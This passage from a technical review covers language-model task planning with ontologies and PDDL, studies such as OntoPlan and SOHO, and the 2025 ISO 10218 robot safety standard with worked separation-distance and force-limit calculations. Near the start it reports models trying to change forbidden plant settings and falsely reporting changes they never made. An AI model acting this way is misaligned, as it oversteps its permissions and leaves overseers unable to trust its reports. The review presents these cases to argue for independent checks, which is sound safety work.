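Rejecting a name and offering the valid ones can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. If the plant introduces a variant C and nobody updates the list, the software will reject a worker's request for a C plate and reply that the valid plates are A and B, and the model may then pick B. Chethan's questions could not reveal this problem because the right name was always on the list. The reply should also let the model ask the worker.

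Permission also needs its own check. Joo and Kim let models change settings on the running plant through software that checked each command against the settings and limits allowed for that run. The models did not know in advance which setting they were allowed to change. The software refused 25 of 61 commands, and 15 of the refused commands named a real setting that was off limits. The most frequent of these was the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's ontology recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The models were following correct advice about the plant, but they would have changed a forbidden setting if the software had not checked their commands.

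In at least 4 of the 14 runs, the models also reported changes they had not made. One reported five changes in just over three hours without issuing any commands. So at the gearbox station, the record that all six screws are tight should come from the torque sensor in the driver, not from the model's report.

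## Planning a robot's task from an ontology: OntoPlan and related systems

A command to tighten screw_3 before anyone has put the plate on would still pass a check against a list of valid names. To reject it, a program needs a description of what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Symbolic planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, provides these descriptions.

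### States, actions and a rejected plan

A symbolic planner describes the world at one moment as a set of facts, called a state. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be in the state before it can start, and effects, which are facts that it adds or removes. If S is the current state, an action is allowed when all its preconditions are in S, and it leads to the new state

S′ = (S − removed facts) ∪ added facts

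A plan is valid if every action is allowed when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. A program can check a plan quickly by going through it once, but finding one is harder because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and search the most promising states first.

Many planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (kinds of fact) and the actions. A problem file lists the particular objects, the facts at the start and the goal. For the gearbox station, the domain file could contain this action:

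```
(:action tighten
  :parameters   (?r - robot ?t - tool ?s - screw
                 ?p - plate ?w - worker)
  :precondition (and (requires ?s ?t) (holds ?r ?t)
                     (fastens ?s ?p)  (seated ?p)
                     (isClear ?w))
  :effect       (tight ?s))
```

The names with question marks are variables, and the word after each hyphen gives the variable's type. Suppose the gripper is empty, driver_1 is on the bench and plate_B_07 is still on the rack. A language model proposes to pick up driver_1 and then tighten screw_1. Picking up the driver is allowed, and it adds the fact that arm_1 holds driver_1. The checker then looks up the preconditions for tightening:

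```
requires(screw_1, driver_1)     present
holds(arm_1, driver_1)          present
fastens(screw_1, plate_B_07)    present
seated(plate_B_07)              missing
isClear(worker_1)               present
```

It rejects the plan because nobody has seated the plate. Given the goal of six tight screws, a planner would find the missing steps itself: fetch the plate, set it on the housing, pick up the driver and tighten each screw. (The example leaves out inserting the screws.)

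Standard PDDL treats a missing fact as false, as a database does. Tightening requires a positive *isClear* fact, so the planner won't schedule it if that fact is missing because a carton blocks the camera. Even if the fact is correct during planning, it may no longer be true when the robot acts, so the robot's controller has to check again before the driver turns.

### OntoPlan: the model states the goal and a planner finds the steps

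A language model can write a PDDL problem from a description of the scene, but it may omit starting facts or misuse predicates. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the facts in an ontology-based store that shares its vocabulary with the planner. Every class in the ontology corresponds to one PDDL type, and every property to a predicate with the same name. Software can therefore copy the current facts into the problem file, so the model never has to write them.

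A reasoner adds whatever follows from the recorded facts. When the robot carries a toothbrush into another room, the software records only that the robot has moved, and the reasoner derives that the toothbrush is there too. In one test scene, the reasoner expanded 2,908 recorded facts to 19,394.

One of the test instructions was to wash Sam's T-shirt, which is on a bed, and put it back on the bed. OntoPlan divides such a job among four agents, which are copies of one language model with different instructions:

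1. The first decides whether the request is clear enough or whether to ask the user a question.
2. The next searches the store for the T-shirt, the bed and the washer, without reading the whole scene.
3. Another writes the conditions that the plan must meet. The T-shirt has to be in the running washer at some point and on the bed at the end.
4. The last arranges these conditions as subgoals and passes them to Fast Downward, an established planner, which searches for the actions. If the planner fails, the agent revises the subgoals using its error report.

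The T-shirt is on the bed from the start, so a planner given only the final condition would correctly return an empty plan. The model can also output conditions that must hold throughout the plan, such as keeping a certain door closed. At the gearbox station, the instruction "tighten the cover, but don't reach across me" would need such a condition.

### Executable plans for the wrong goal

Nam and colleagues tested OntoPlan on five indoor environments from a public dataset, with 19 to 36 rooms each. They used three versions of each environment. The small versions contained 50 to 121 objects and the large ones up to 1,269. Ten instructions per version gave 150 tasks, nearly all of them household chores.

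None of these tests was industrial, and no robot moved. The software received a complete and correct list of facts about each scene and carried out the plans only by updating that list. The tests therefore measured the quality of the plans, as the researchers acknowledge, but not the performance of cameras and grippers or the effect of people walking into the robot's path.

OntoPlan was compared with two earlier systems, SayPlan and DELTA. SayPlan searches a map of the scene, gives the language model the relevant part as text and has it write the actions. DELTA has the model write its own PDDL files for a planner. All three systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

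| | OntoPlan | SayPlan | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a plan | 99% | 66% | 44% |
| Plan ran without error | 99% | 39% | 17% |
| Task succeeded | 89% | 27% | 13% |
| Tokens per task | 18,100 | 216,000 | 100,600 |

Many of the baselines' failures were formal errors. In 61 of the 150 tasks, DELTA's model used an object it had not declared, and in 44 tasks SayPlan's model issued an invalid search command. Current models would make far fewer such errors, so the gap in success is probably smaller now.

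The researchers also removed parts of OntoPlan to test their contributions. When the model wrote the actions itself, without the planner, subgoals or error reports, success fell from 89% to 31%. These three parts together therefore account for most of the success. When the model received the whole scene as text instead of querying the ontology, success hardly changed, at 87%, but token use in large scenes rose from 19,700 to 72,700 per task. The queries therefore mainly save money and time. No variant replaced the ontology with an ordinary database of the same facts, so the ontology's separate contribution remains unmeasured, as in Chethan's Siemens experiment.

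OntoPlan returned 149 plans. All ran without error, but 16 did not do what the user asked. In 13 of the 17 failed tasks, the model picked the wrong object or place. For example, it interpreted "the study" as a bedroom when the user meant the home office.

Another failure matters more for a shared workspace. The user said a corridor was being cleaned and asked the robot to go through the living room. The model omitted this condition, and the planner returned an otherwise valid route. In a cobot cell, the omitted condition could be the worker's request to keep the driver away from the left side of the housing. A plan checker would not detect the omission, because it checks only the conditions it receives.

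Nam and colleagues suggest verifying the chosen objects and conditions in future work. A simple version would show them to the worker before the arm moves, for example plate_B_07, six screws, and keeping off the left side. The worker could correct a wrong item in a few seconds, whereas the full list of robot actions would be tedious to read and an omission would not be obvious in it.

### Ambiguous and impossible requests

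Another ten instructions depended on information that only the user had, such as which book somebody was reading yesterday. When an automatic reply told OntoPlan to make reasonable assumptions, it returned eight executable plans, but only one reached the goal. When a person answered its questions, it returned ten executable plans, and eight reached the goal. SayPlan and DELTA, which cannot ask questions, never reached the goal. Ten tasks give only a rough estimate, but seven of the eight executable plans based on assumptions missed the goal, which is a good reason not to treat an executable plan as evidence that the system understood the instruction.

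Asking the user did not always help. One user wanted a pillow from John's room, which OntoPlan took to be the playroom. The user replied that John's room was a bedroom but did not say which one, and the resulting plan still failed.

Ten more instructions were impossible to carry out. OntoPlan questioned nine of them, for instance by reporting that it could find no skateboard. For the other, a request to turn on a book, it planned to turn on a lamp.

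In one of the nine, the user asked for a book from another floor and told the robot to avoid the stairs because a baby was on them. OntoPlan replied that the only route used the stairs and asked whether to take it anyway. Nam and colleagues count this as an appropriate response because the system did not go ahead without asking. In a factory, I would not want software to offer to drop a condition that protects somebody. It should report that the job is impossible under that condition and leave any exception to a person with the authority to make one.

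Moving OntoPlan to a factory would also take engineering work. Its 16 actions include moving, opening, picking and placing, but not driving screws. An engineer would have to extend both the ontology and the PDDL domain for each new ability. Cameras or other sensors would have to supply the facts that OntoPlan took from the dataset.

### AssemMate: compressing the graph for the model

OntoPlan saves tokens by fetching only the relevant facts. *AssemMate* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compresses a product's whole assembly graph and feeds it to the language model as lists of numbers. One network encodes each part, tool and relation by its connections in the graph, and another encodes its name. Two small trained components then convert these codes into the form the language model uses for its input. The language model, a small version of Llama 3, stays unchanged.

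The researchers trained AssemMate on the assembly graphs of 12 pressure-reducing valves and tested it on those of six products. On simple questions, such as which tool a step uses, it was right 82.1% of the time and took 0.48 seconds on average. With the same graph written out as text, the model took 1.50 seconds and was right 75.7% of the time, or 78.4% after further training. AssemMate's gain of 3.7 points over the further-trained version is the fairer comparison, because AssemMate was also trained on such questions. Zheng and colleagues emphasize the gain of 6.4 points over the version without that training.

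For harder questions, AssemMate had to list all the parts and tools for a step in order, so that the answer could serve as a plan for grasping. It scored 66.7% for the order and 65.3% for the content. It then directed a real robot to pick parts out of a pile and scored 64.3% on a measure of how efficiently it planned its grasps.

Unlike OntoPlan's household material, this is industrial, but AssemMate's results are not good enough for planning. Once a program has identified the step, an ordinary graph query returns the stored tool every time, while AssemMate answers almost one in five simple questions wrongly. An engineer also cannot tell from the numbers which fact led to an answer, and a stronger model would raise the scores without solving that problem. AssemMate's speed may outweigh these drawbacks for a worker who can look at the valve and judge the answer, but a planner should get its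 facts from queries.

### SOHO: planning around a person

OntoPlan's plans contain only the robot's actions. At the gearbox station, the worker does much of the job, and a planner cannot control how long a person takes to seat a plate. In *Enhancing Awareness of Industrial Robots in Collaborative Manufacturing*, Umbrico, Cesta and Orlandini address this with SOHO, an ontology for human–robot collaboration from the EU research project Sharework. Their system generates its planning models from the ontology without a language model.

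In SOHO, each operation requires certain capabilities, and a rule infers who can perform it. A robot can grasp objects, for instance, only if one of its parts is a gripper. If the worker's screwdriver is missing and the robot has its own, the planner can give the screws to the robot. Tasks in the shared cell follow one of four patterns:

- *Independent*: the worker or the robot handles an object alone.
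- *Simultaneous*: they do different operations on the same object, and these may overlap in time.
- *Sequential*: they work on the same object in a fixed order.
- *Supportive*: they do the same operation together, starting and finishing at the same time.

A program converts this knowledge into timelines instead of PDDL. A timeline shows what the worker or the robot does over a period, and each activity has a shortest and a longest duration. If a worker normally takes 20 seconds to seat a plate, give or take 5, the plan allows between 15 and 25 seconds. The planner treats the worker's activities as outside its control. It decides when the robot starts an activity but not when the activity ends, because somebody nearby may slow the arm down or stop it.

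Umbrico and colleagues applied SOHO to four industrial pilot stations, for car doors, electrical connectors, rotary tables and train window frames, and to a general task in which a worker and a robot assemble a mosaic. The rotary table is the closest to the gearbox. A worker places eight bolts in their holes, and a robot arm tightens each one once it is in place. In the pilot, the robot reacted to bolts as it detected them. If the vision software reported a bolt as newly placed when it was already there, the knowledge base detected the contradiction and did not start a new task. For the evaluation, the researchers modeled the whole job in advance and left perception out.

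Generating a planning model took 4 to 9 seconds for the industrial stations and about 20 seconds for the mosaic, which has far more parts. All five knowledge bases passed consistency checks, and a planner accepted the models. These results are good evidence that an ontology can describe real shared stations well enough to plan from. The evaluation did not include people and robots carrying out the plans, so it provides no evidence about the workers' safety or the stations' output.

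### When a language model supplies the facts

A knowledge engineer built each of SOHO's knowledge bases by hand, using forms filled in by production experts. In *Robot Situation and Task Awareness using Large Language Models and Ontologies*, Molina, Ruiz-Celada and colleagues use a language model for part of this work. A user describes the scene in ordinary words, and GPT-4o-mini extracts the objects, their attributes and their relations, choosing from lists of permitted terms. If an object fits no class, the software looks for the most similar one. For example, a black pan is classified as a Skillet.

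The user's description can supply details the cameras miss, or it can state the goal. A program then matches the ontology with an expert-written PDDL domain file and generates the problem file. It warns the user if a predicate has no counterpart. Molina and colleagues illustrate the method with a kitchen example and report no test of its accuracy.

Such a system has a circularity problem. The checker compares a plan with the recorded facts, so if a language model records a fact wrongly, the checker relies on that mistake. For example, if the worker says "the plate's on there already", meaning the rack, the model might record seated(plate_B_07). The checker would then accept the plan from the start of this section, which it had rightly rejected. OntoPlan's 149 executable plans are not evidence against this problem, because its facts were assumed to be correct.

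The Barcelona system can also add a further mistake when the model's output conflicts with the ontology, which may be a sign that the output is wrong. In its ontology, an object can only be *in* something that is a Location. When the model output that a pot was in a fridge, and Fridge was not a kind of Location, the software kept the relation and added the fridge to the class of Locations. This is sensible for a fridge, but the same procedure could cause an error at the gearbox station, where *isNear* links a worker to a robot. If the user mentions that the rack is near the arm and the model outputs "rack_1 isNear arm_1", the software would classify the rack as a Worker. Under the rule in the station's ontology, an arm holding the driver would then wait for approval from the rack.

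An OWL reasoner would draw the same conclusion from the definition of *isNear*. To prevent it, the ontology must also state that nothing can be both a worker and a rack, so that the reasoner reports a contradiction that somebody can investigate. But no such statement would catch the false report that the plate is seated, because plates are often seated.

Language models can get rules wrong as well as facts. In *Towards Explainable Commonsense Reasoning*, Naqvi, Sarkar and colleagues used language models both to write 50 statements about manufacturing and to turn them into ontology rules. The models often invented predicates, so the researchers gave them templates with standard terms. With these templates, 86% of the classes the system assigned were correct, and it found 78% of the classes in a hand-made reference. Of the relations it assigned, 90% were correct.

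One of the paper's examples contains an error that these scores would not reveal. The statement that drying should follow painting is turned into a rule that every drying process follows a painting process, when it should say that every painting process is followed by a drying process. In a plant that also dries washed parts, a reasoner would conclude that those parts had been painted. The rule uses only standard terms and runs, so only a reader who understands both the statement and the rule will notice the error.

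### Reading a robot's description file

A robot's manufacturer describes its body in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which lists the rigid parts and the joints between them. URDF does not state what the parts are for, so engineers have to guess from names such as "r_gripper_tool_frame". *Extracting Semantics* describes an attempt to have a language model make these guesses and add the robot's sensors and grippers to an ontology.

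The procedure first picks out likely sensors at the ends of the robot's branches and finds where each one is attached. The model then classifies each part, first into a general class and then into a more specific one, and groups parts that belong to one device, such as the color and depth frames of a camera. The model generates several answers to each question, and the software takes the majority answer. The software also rejects any part not in the file and any class not in the ontology.

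The researchers tried this on three service robots with gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model small enough to run on a robot. They describe the results for each robot but give no overall accuracy figure. The system found 10 sensor units on TIAGo, 12 on PR2 and 26 on Pepper. It classified most of them sensibly, along with Pepper's five-fingered hands. But it classified Pepper's chest button, which people press to get the robot's attention, as a bumper, which detects collisions. On TIAGo and PR2, it labeled the tool frame, which is a reference point and not a physical part, as the housing of a tool.

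Classifying in stages makes such errors hard to undo, because choosing the wrong general class rules out the correct subclass. Majority voting removes random errors but not ones the model makes consistently. The task should be easier for an industrial arm than for a humanoid, because an arm has fewer parts to confuse, but the possible errors are more serious. If a model classified an arm's stop button as an ordinary input, the robot could give a worker false instructions about how to stop it.

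*Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of machines: a mobile manipulator, a quadruped, a humanoid, a wheeled vehicle and an aircraft. The system guarantees that its output uses only terms from the chosen ontology, but it could still choose the wrong term, such as classifying a chest button as a bumper. Checks by a reasoner and corrections by people are still future work.

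### Independent sources for each fact

Confirming a fact with something other than the model that wrote it avoids this circularity. The screw-fastening design by Wickramarachchi and colleagues at Bosch does this in several places, although it is only a proposal with no reported experiment. Its planner can hold back from acting on a fact with a low confidence value, and a misread thread size will usually show up as a mismatch with the design drawing of the hole.

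The most useful check is the torque as the driver turns the screw. If it rises too steeply, the threads have probably crossed, whatever the knowledge graph contains. The robot then stops, reverses, realigns the screw and tries again, and calls a person if that fails.

The proposed system would also learn from such events. After repeated crossed threads, it might suggest lowering the torque limit for that screw and material from 0.60 to 0.55 newton-meters, but an expert would have to approve the change before it entered the graph. Wickramarachchi and colleagues write that the guarantee for a checked plan holds only "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions".

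At the gearbox station, each precondition for tightening could have its own source. The parts list specifies which driver a screw requires, and a sensor in the tool holder detects whether the arm has taken it. A force reading confirms that the plate is seated, or the worker presses a button to confirm it. A scanner detects whether the worker is clear. The language model then only has to identify which plate the worker wants and under what conditions, and the worker can check that on a screen before anything moves.

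## The 2025 edition of the industrial robot safety standard, ISO 10218

A scanner that reports whether the worker is clear can also stop the arm directly, whatever the plan contains. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for such stops. New editions of both its parts appeared in 2025. The standard is not a law, although laws can give it legal weight.

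### Duties of the robot maker and the integrator

*Part 1: Industrial robots* (ISO, 2025) addresses the company that makes the arm. It treats the arm as "partly completed machinery", because an arm can't do a job without a gripper, a workpiece and a program. *Part 2: Industrial robot applications and robot cells* (ISO, 2025) addresses the integrator, who builds the arm into a working installation. The integrator may be a specialist firm or the plant's own engineers.

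*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. Makers have to assess the robot's risks using ISO 12100, the general method for machinery. The arm must stay in a safe position if the power fails. Makers also have to document how reliable each safety function is and how quickly it responds, because integrators need the response times to calculate how far away people must stay.

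The integrator assesses the whole installation, which ISO calls a robot application: the arm with its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. The 2025 edition does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that stops at a light touch can still injure somebody if it is holding a knife. A small load can also be more harmful than a large one, and ISO gives the example of a hot metal bolt and a box of tissues. At the gearbox station, the integrator would have to consider the driver bit and the edges of the cover plate as well as the arm.

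### Changes since 2011

The 2011 edition listed four methods of collaborative work but gave little detail. In 2016 a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added limits on force, pressure and speed, so integrators had to combine the two documents. ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the 2025 edition, mainly into Part 2. The table draws on the comparison by Hartmann and colleagues and on page counts from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

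| | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative work | Four methods, little detail | Detailed requirements, mostly from ISO/TS 15066 |
| Tasks in the integrator's risk assessment | 10 | 22, from commissioning to disposal |
| Reliability of the robot's safety functions | One level for all robots | Two levels, depending on mass, force and speed |
| Safety settings in software | No specific rules | Checksums and protection against unauthorized changes |
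| Cybersecurity | Not covered | Threat assessment required |
| Pages in Parts 1 and 2 | 50 and 72 | 95 and 223 |

The standard gives some parts of the specification more force than others. The formula for the distance between person and robot is in a normative annex, so integrators must follow it. The limits for contact with the body are in an informative annex, as is the method for measuring contact, so both count as guidance. But the main text requires integrators to measure forces and pressures and refers them to the table of limits, so an integrator who used different limits would need a good justification.

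### Four collaborative techniques

- *Hand-guided control*: a worker leads the arm by hand.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance.
- *Power and force limiting*: the robot may touch a person, but only below set limits of force and pressure.
- *Monitored standstill*: the robot stays still with its power on while a safety function checks that it does not move. The 2011 edition called this a safety-rated monitored stop.

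The gearbox station could use several of these techniques in one cycle. The arm would fetch a plate from the rack under separation monitoring, stand still while the worker seats the plate, and limit its force when working next to the worker's hands. The integrator also has to make the transitions between techniques safe.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common form of separation monitoring. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at normal speed while both fields are clear and stops when somebody enters the inner one. Between the two boundaries, its speed falls linearly as the person approaches. If the boundaries are 1 and 2 meters from the arm, it runs at half speed when the person is 1.5 meters away.

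### The separation distance

The formula from ISO/TS 15066 determines how large these fields must be:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. The other terms are:

- S_h, how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes
- S_r, how far the robot moves before it starts to brake
- S_s, how far the robot moves while braking
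- C, how far part of the body can reach into the field before the sensor detects it
- Z_d and Z_r, the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

Suppose the arm at the gearbox station moves toward the worker at 1 m/s. The worker walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that another standard, ISO 13855, prescribes for such calculations. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) assume the other values in an experiment with a UR10e arm, reported in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*: a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 0.25 meters, which replaces the last three terms here. At that braking rate, the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop.

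| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 m |
| S_r | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| S_s | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | | 0.25 m |
| S_p | | 1.48 m |

The person's own movement is the largest term in the separation distance. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s reduces the distance to 0.70 meters, mostly because a slower arm takes less time to stop. Within 0.49 meters, the arm may not move toward the worker at all. Work that two people would share at one bench happens closer than that, so separation monitoring alone would keep the arm idle for much of the job.

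The calculated distance depends heavily on the assumed human speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, and allows 0.23 seconds for the robot to react and stop. A person moving at that speed would cover 18 centimeters in that time. ISO 13855 prescribes 2 m/s for a reaching hand, which would give 46 centimeters. A hand reaching quickly for a dropped screw could therefore cover the paper's distance before the arm had stopped, although the paper calls that distance conservative.

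### A language model inside the stopping loop

If the scanner sent its reading to a language model that took two seconds to decide whether the arm should stop, the reaction time would rise from 0.15 to 2.15 seconds. In those two extra seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 meters, and the formula allows for another 2 meters of movement by the arm. The separation distance would therefore grow from 1.48 to 6.68 meters, which would take up a good part of a workshop.

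If the plant kept the original distance, the person and the arm would close the gap in less than 0.6 seconds. The arm would begin to brake about a second and a half after hitting the person.

A faster model would help, but even a delay of 0.2 seconds adds half a meter. The calculation also has to use the longest possible delay, and a language model's response time varies with the length of its answer and the load on its server. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with walking robots, whose stopping time depends on their balancing software and on where they are in a step. The paper bases its distance on the longest stopping time measured and does not claim the distance is certified. A safety scanner connected to a safety controller avoids this problem because their makers can state a maximum response time.

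### Force and pressure limits

Power and force limiting lets people work closer to the robot. Integrators have to distinguish two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something, for example by trapping a finger between the plate and the housing. In transient contact, the robot hits a body part that can move away.

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for 29 body regions, based on the onset of pain. For quasi-static contact, it allows a force of 140 newtons on the hands and fingers, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. An arm that stays within the limit for a worker's hands could therefore still exceed the limit for the face if the worker bends down to look for a screw. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps the specification's values. The new edition also requires a specific assessment of possible contact with the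 face or head.

Pressure has its own limits because a small contact area concentrates the force. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimeter over an area of 10 square centimeters, but 1,400 through a driver tip of 0.1 square centimeters. Integrators can reduce the pressure by rounding edges, enlarging contact surfaces or adding soft material, but a driver's tip must stay narrow. At the gearbox station, a retractable sleeve around the bit would be better.

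Integrators must then measure the contacts with special instruments, and they rely on experience to choose the worst points. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that simulations could find these points and reduce the number of measurements. The measurements apply only to the tools, loads and speeds tested. If a language model sends the arm to fetch a heavier plate with a sharper edge, they may no longer be valid.

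### Performance levels

These limits protect the worker only if the functions that enforce them work. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect people, for example when a scanner circuit no longer triggers a stop.

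| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The times assume continuous operation. They are averages over many machines, so a time of a thousand years does not mean that a single scanner will last that long. In addition to the failure rate, engineers must show that the design can cope with faults and that the software was developed properly.

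The 2011 edition generally required PL d. The new edition still requires it for most robots but accepts PL b for those in a new Class I. The moving arm of a Class I robot may weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 250 mm/s. The arm in the example above moves at 1 m/s, so it is in Class II and needs PL d. Part 2 also has a binding table of minimum levels for particular safety functions.

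Nobody can currently assign such a level to a language model. Its mistakes depend on the wording of a request and the situation on the bench, so they do not occur at a steady rate as component failures do. Even if they did, showing fewer than one dangerous mistake per million hours with 95% confidence would take about three million hours of testing without one such mistake. The tests would have to start again whenever somebody replaced the model.

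### Letting a model propose motions

A language model can still direct the robot if it is not part of the safety functions. While the arm fetches the plate the model chose, a separate safety controller would read the scanner, monitor the arm's speed and stop the arm if necessary, without waiting for the model. A two-second delay by the model would then only slow the work.

This works only if the model cannot change the safety settings. The checksums in the new edition help because they reveal when a person or software has altered the configuration. The cybersecurity requirements matter too, because a message that reaches the model through a plant network must not be able to switch off the scanner.

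Limits on speed and distance don't cover every hazard. An arm that stays within them could still drop a plate if the model's plan had it grip the wrong edge. The integrator validates the task program as part of the application, but a language model may write a new program for every request, and the integrator can't test programs that don't exist yet. Integrators could validate a range of permitted tools, parts, grips, speeds and areas of the bench, and have ordinary software reject any plan outside that range. Adding a new tool would then require a new assessment, but changing the order of approved steps might not.

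### Enforcing the distance in the motion controller

A certified stop keeps people safe but can make a robot very slow. The usual calculation of the separation limit assumes the person is always walking straight toward the arm, even when they are standing still. Parma and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost time by measuring how the person is moving and building the limit into the motion controller.

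Their method uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the situation is safe and zero at the limit. Here, *h* is the smallest distance that the person and the arm would reach if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus the minimum gap of 0.25 meters. The prediction includes the person's acceleration. The controller may choose only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ sets how late the controller intervenes. With γ at 9.65 per second, *h* may shrink by at most 0.97 m/s when it stands at 0.1 meters, and by a tenth of that at 0.01 meters. At zero, it may not shrink at all. The arm can therefore approach the limit, but only ever more slowly. The controller recalculates this 500 times a second.

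The researchers compared three controllers in simulations of 15,000 seconds each, in which the arm repeatedly picked up and placed objects:

| | Usual speed limit | Barrier function, free to leave the path | Barrier function, kept near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Planned points reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average share of planned speed | 15% | n/a | 81% |

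The version that stayed near its path took about 19 seconds per lap, compared with six minutes under the usual limit. It also deviated from the path 63% less on average than the unrestricted version. On the real arm, the reduction was about half. At a shared bench, an arm that swerves freely may hit a fixture or move into the space where the worker expects to be safe.

In the simulations, all three controllers ran against the same recorded human movements. The recorded person could not step back from the arm or lean in to see what it was doing, so the gain in speed may differ in a real cell.

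In the live tests, the gap was also sometimes below the minimum while the arm was still moving toward the person, because the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum gap, which would reduce the speed somewhat. They still conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". That guarantee depends on the person moving as predicted and the arm being able to make the required movement, which did not always happen in the live tests.

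The calculation also missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, and the controller then repeated its previous command. One repeated command is probably harmless, but the software ran in Python on a desktop processor and relied on a camera to track the person, and the paper assigns no performance level to the system. For now, such a controller belongs between the planner and a certified stop, where it can reduce how often the stop is triggered but can't replace it.

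### AI in the standard and its US adoption

Part 2 does not mention artificial intelligence in its clause headings, its list of main changes or the titles of the standards it relies on. Integrators therefore have to apply general requirements for risk assessment, software and validation to AI. They have to decide when an update to a model or an ontology changes the application enough to require a new assessment.

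The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, developed the US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which adopts both parts of ISO 10218. In Robotics & Automation News (2025), A3's director of robotics standards, Carole Franklin, called it a roadmap for safety "in the era of intelligent automation". Many robots apparently use AI that the standard does not specifically address.

The US standard adds a third part for companies that use robot cells. According to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, US and Canadian experts wrote it because ISO standards do not set requirements for users. ANSI lists safe operation and risk assessment among the subjects of Part 3. Part 3 could matter a great deal for language models because the plant may change the prompt, the model or the list of parts long after the integrator has left.

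Standards committees have begun to bring in AI expertise. The engineering consultancy Exponent announced that one of its specialists, Dr. Wang, had joined A3's standards committee. Wang described sharing knowledge from the international AI standards committee with working groups of ISO's robotics committee. But the statement concerned service robots and legged industrial robots, and it gave no requirements or timetable for arms directed by language models.

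## Three systems that let a language model set or write safety limits

Until the standards include specific requirements for language models, the cautious choice is to let a model propose motions but give it no access to the safety settings. Three recent designs do involve a model in those settings. A planner connected to a database of safety standards uses models to read the scene and choose speed and force limits for each request. GPTAlly, developed mainly in Belgium and Japan, turns a worker's remarks about feeling safe into a number that changes how close the robot comes before it stops. In a safety agent from Shanghai, a model helps engineers write a formula while they design the cell, but it is not used once the robot is running.

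### The case for limits that depend on context

A laser scanner measures only how far away something is. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such sensors "semantically blind" because they cannot tell a certified operator from an intruder or normal work from a dangerous movement. At the gearbox station, a worker reaching for a rag and a worker falling toward the arm may be equally far from it. A limit based on distance alone treats them alike, so it stops the arm for the rag and gives no extra warning of the fall.

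*Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that safety slowdowns significantly lengthen a robot's cycle times. Needless slowdowns and stops also give people a reason to bypass the scanner. In their paper on *GPTAlly*, Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues write that anxiety can be dangerous because a nervous person may hesitate or move erratically near the arm, but fixed settings do not account for anxiety.

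A plant can get some of these benefits without a language model. The scheduling method learns from process data to predict how much the existing safety rules will slow the robot in each situation. A planner can use these predictions to choose the next task without changing the rules. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes software that records where people stand in a cell, proposes new zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. This changes the rules through a new configuration, which an engineer can test before anybody relies on it.

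### A planner that looks up the standards

The project *Safety-Aware LLM Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* stores five standards in a graph database. They include ISO 10218, ISO/TS 15066 and the standard for emergency stops. When a worker says "Give me the wrench", the system works as follows:

1. Llama 3.2-Vision, a model that reads images as well as text, describes the scene, including the person's posture and distance from the robot.
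2. A program combines the task, the distance and the scene into a query and fetches the most similar passages from the standards.
3. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, receives the description, the passages, the request and a list of nine permitted actions. It returns a verdict on whether the job is safe, a speed limit, a force limit, its reasoning and a sequence of actions.
4. A Franka Panda arm carries out the actions, in simulation or in a real cell.

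The project's developer tried four scenarios:

| Worker's position | Task | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
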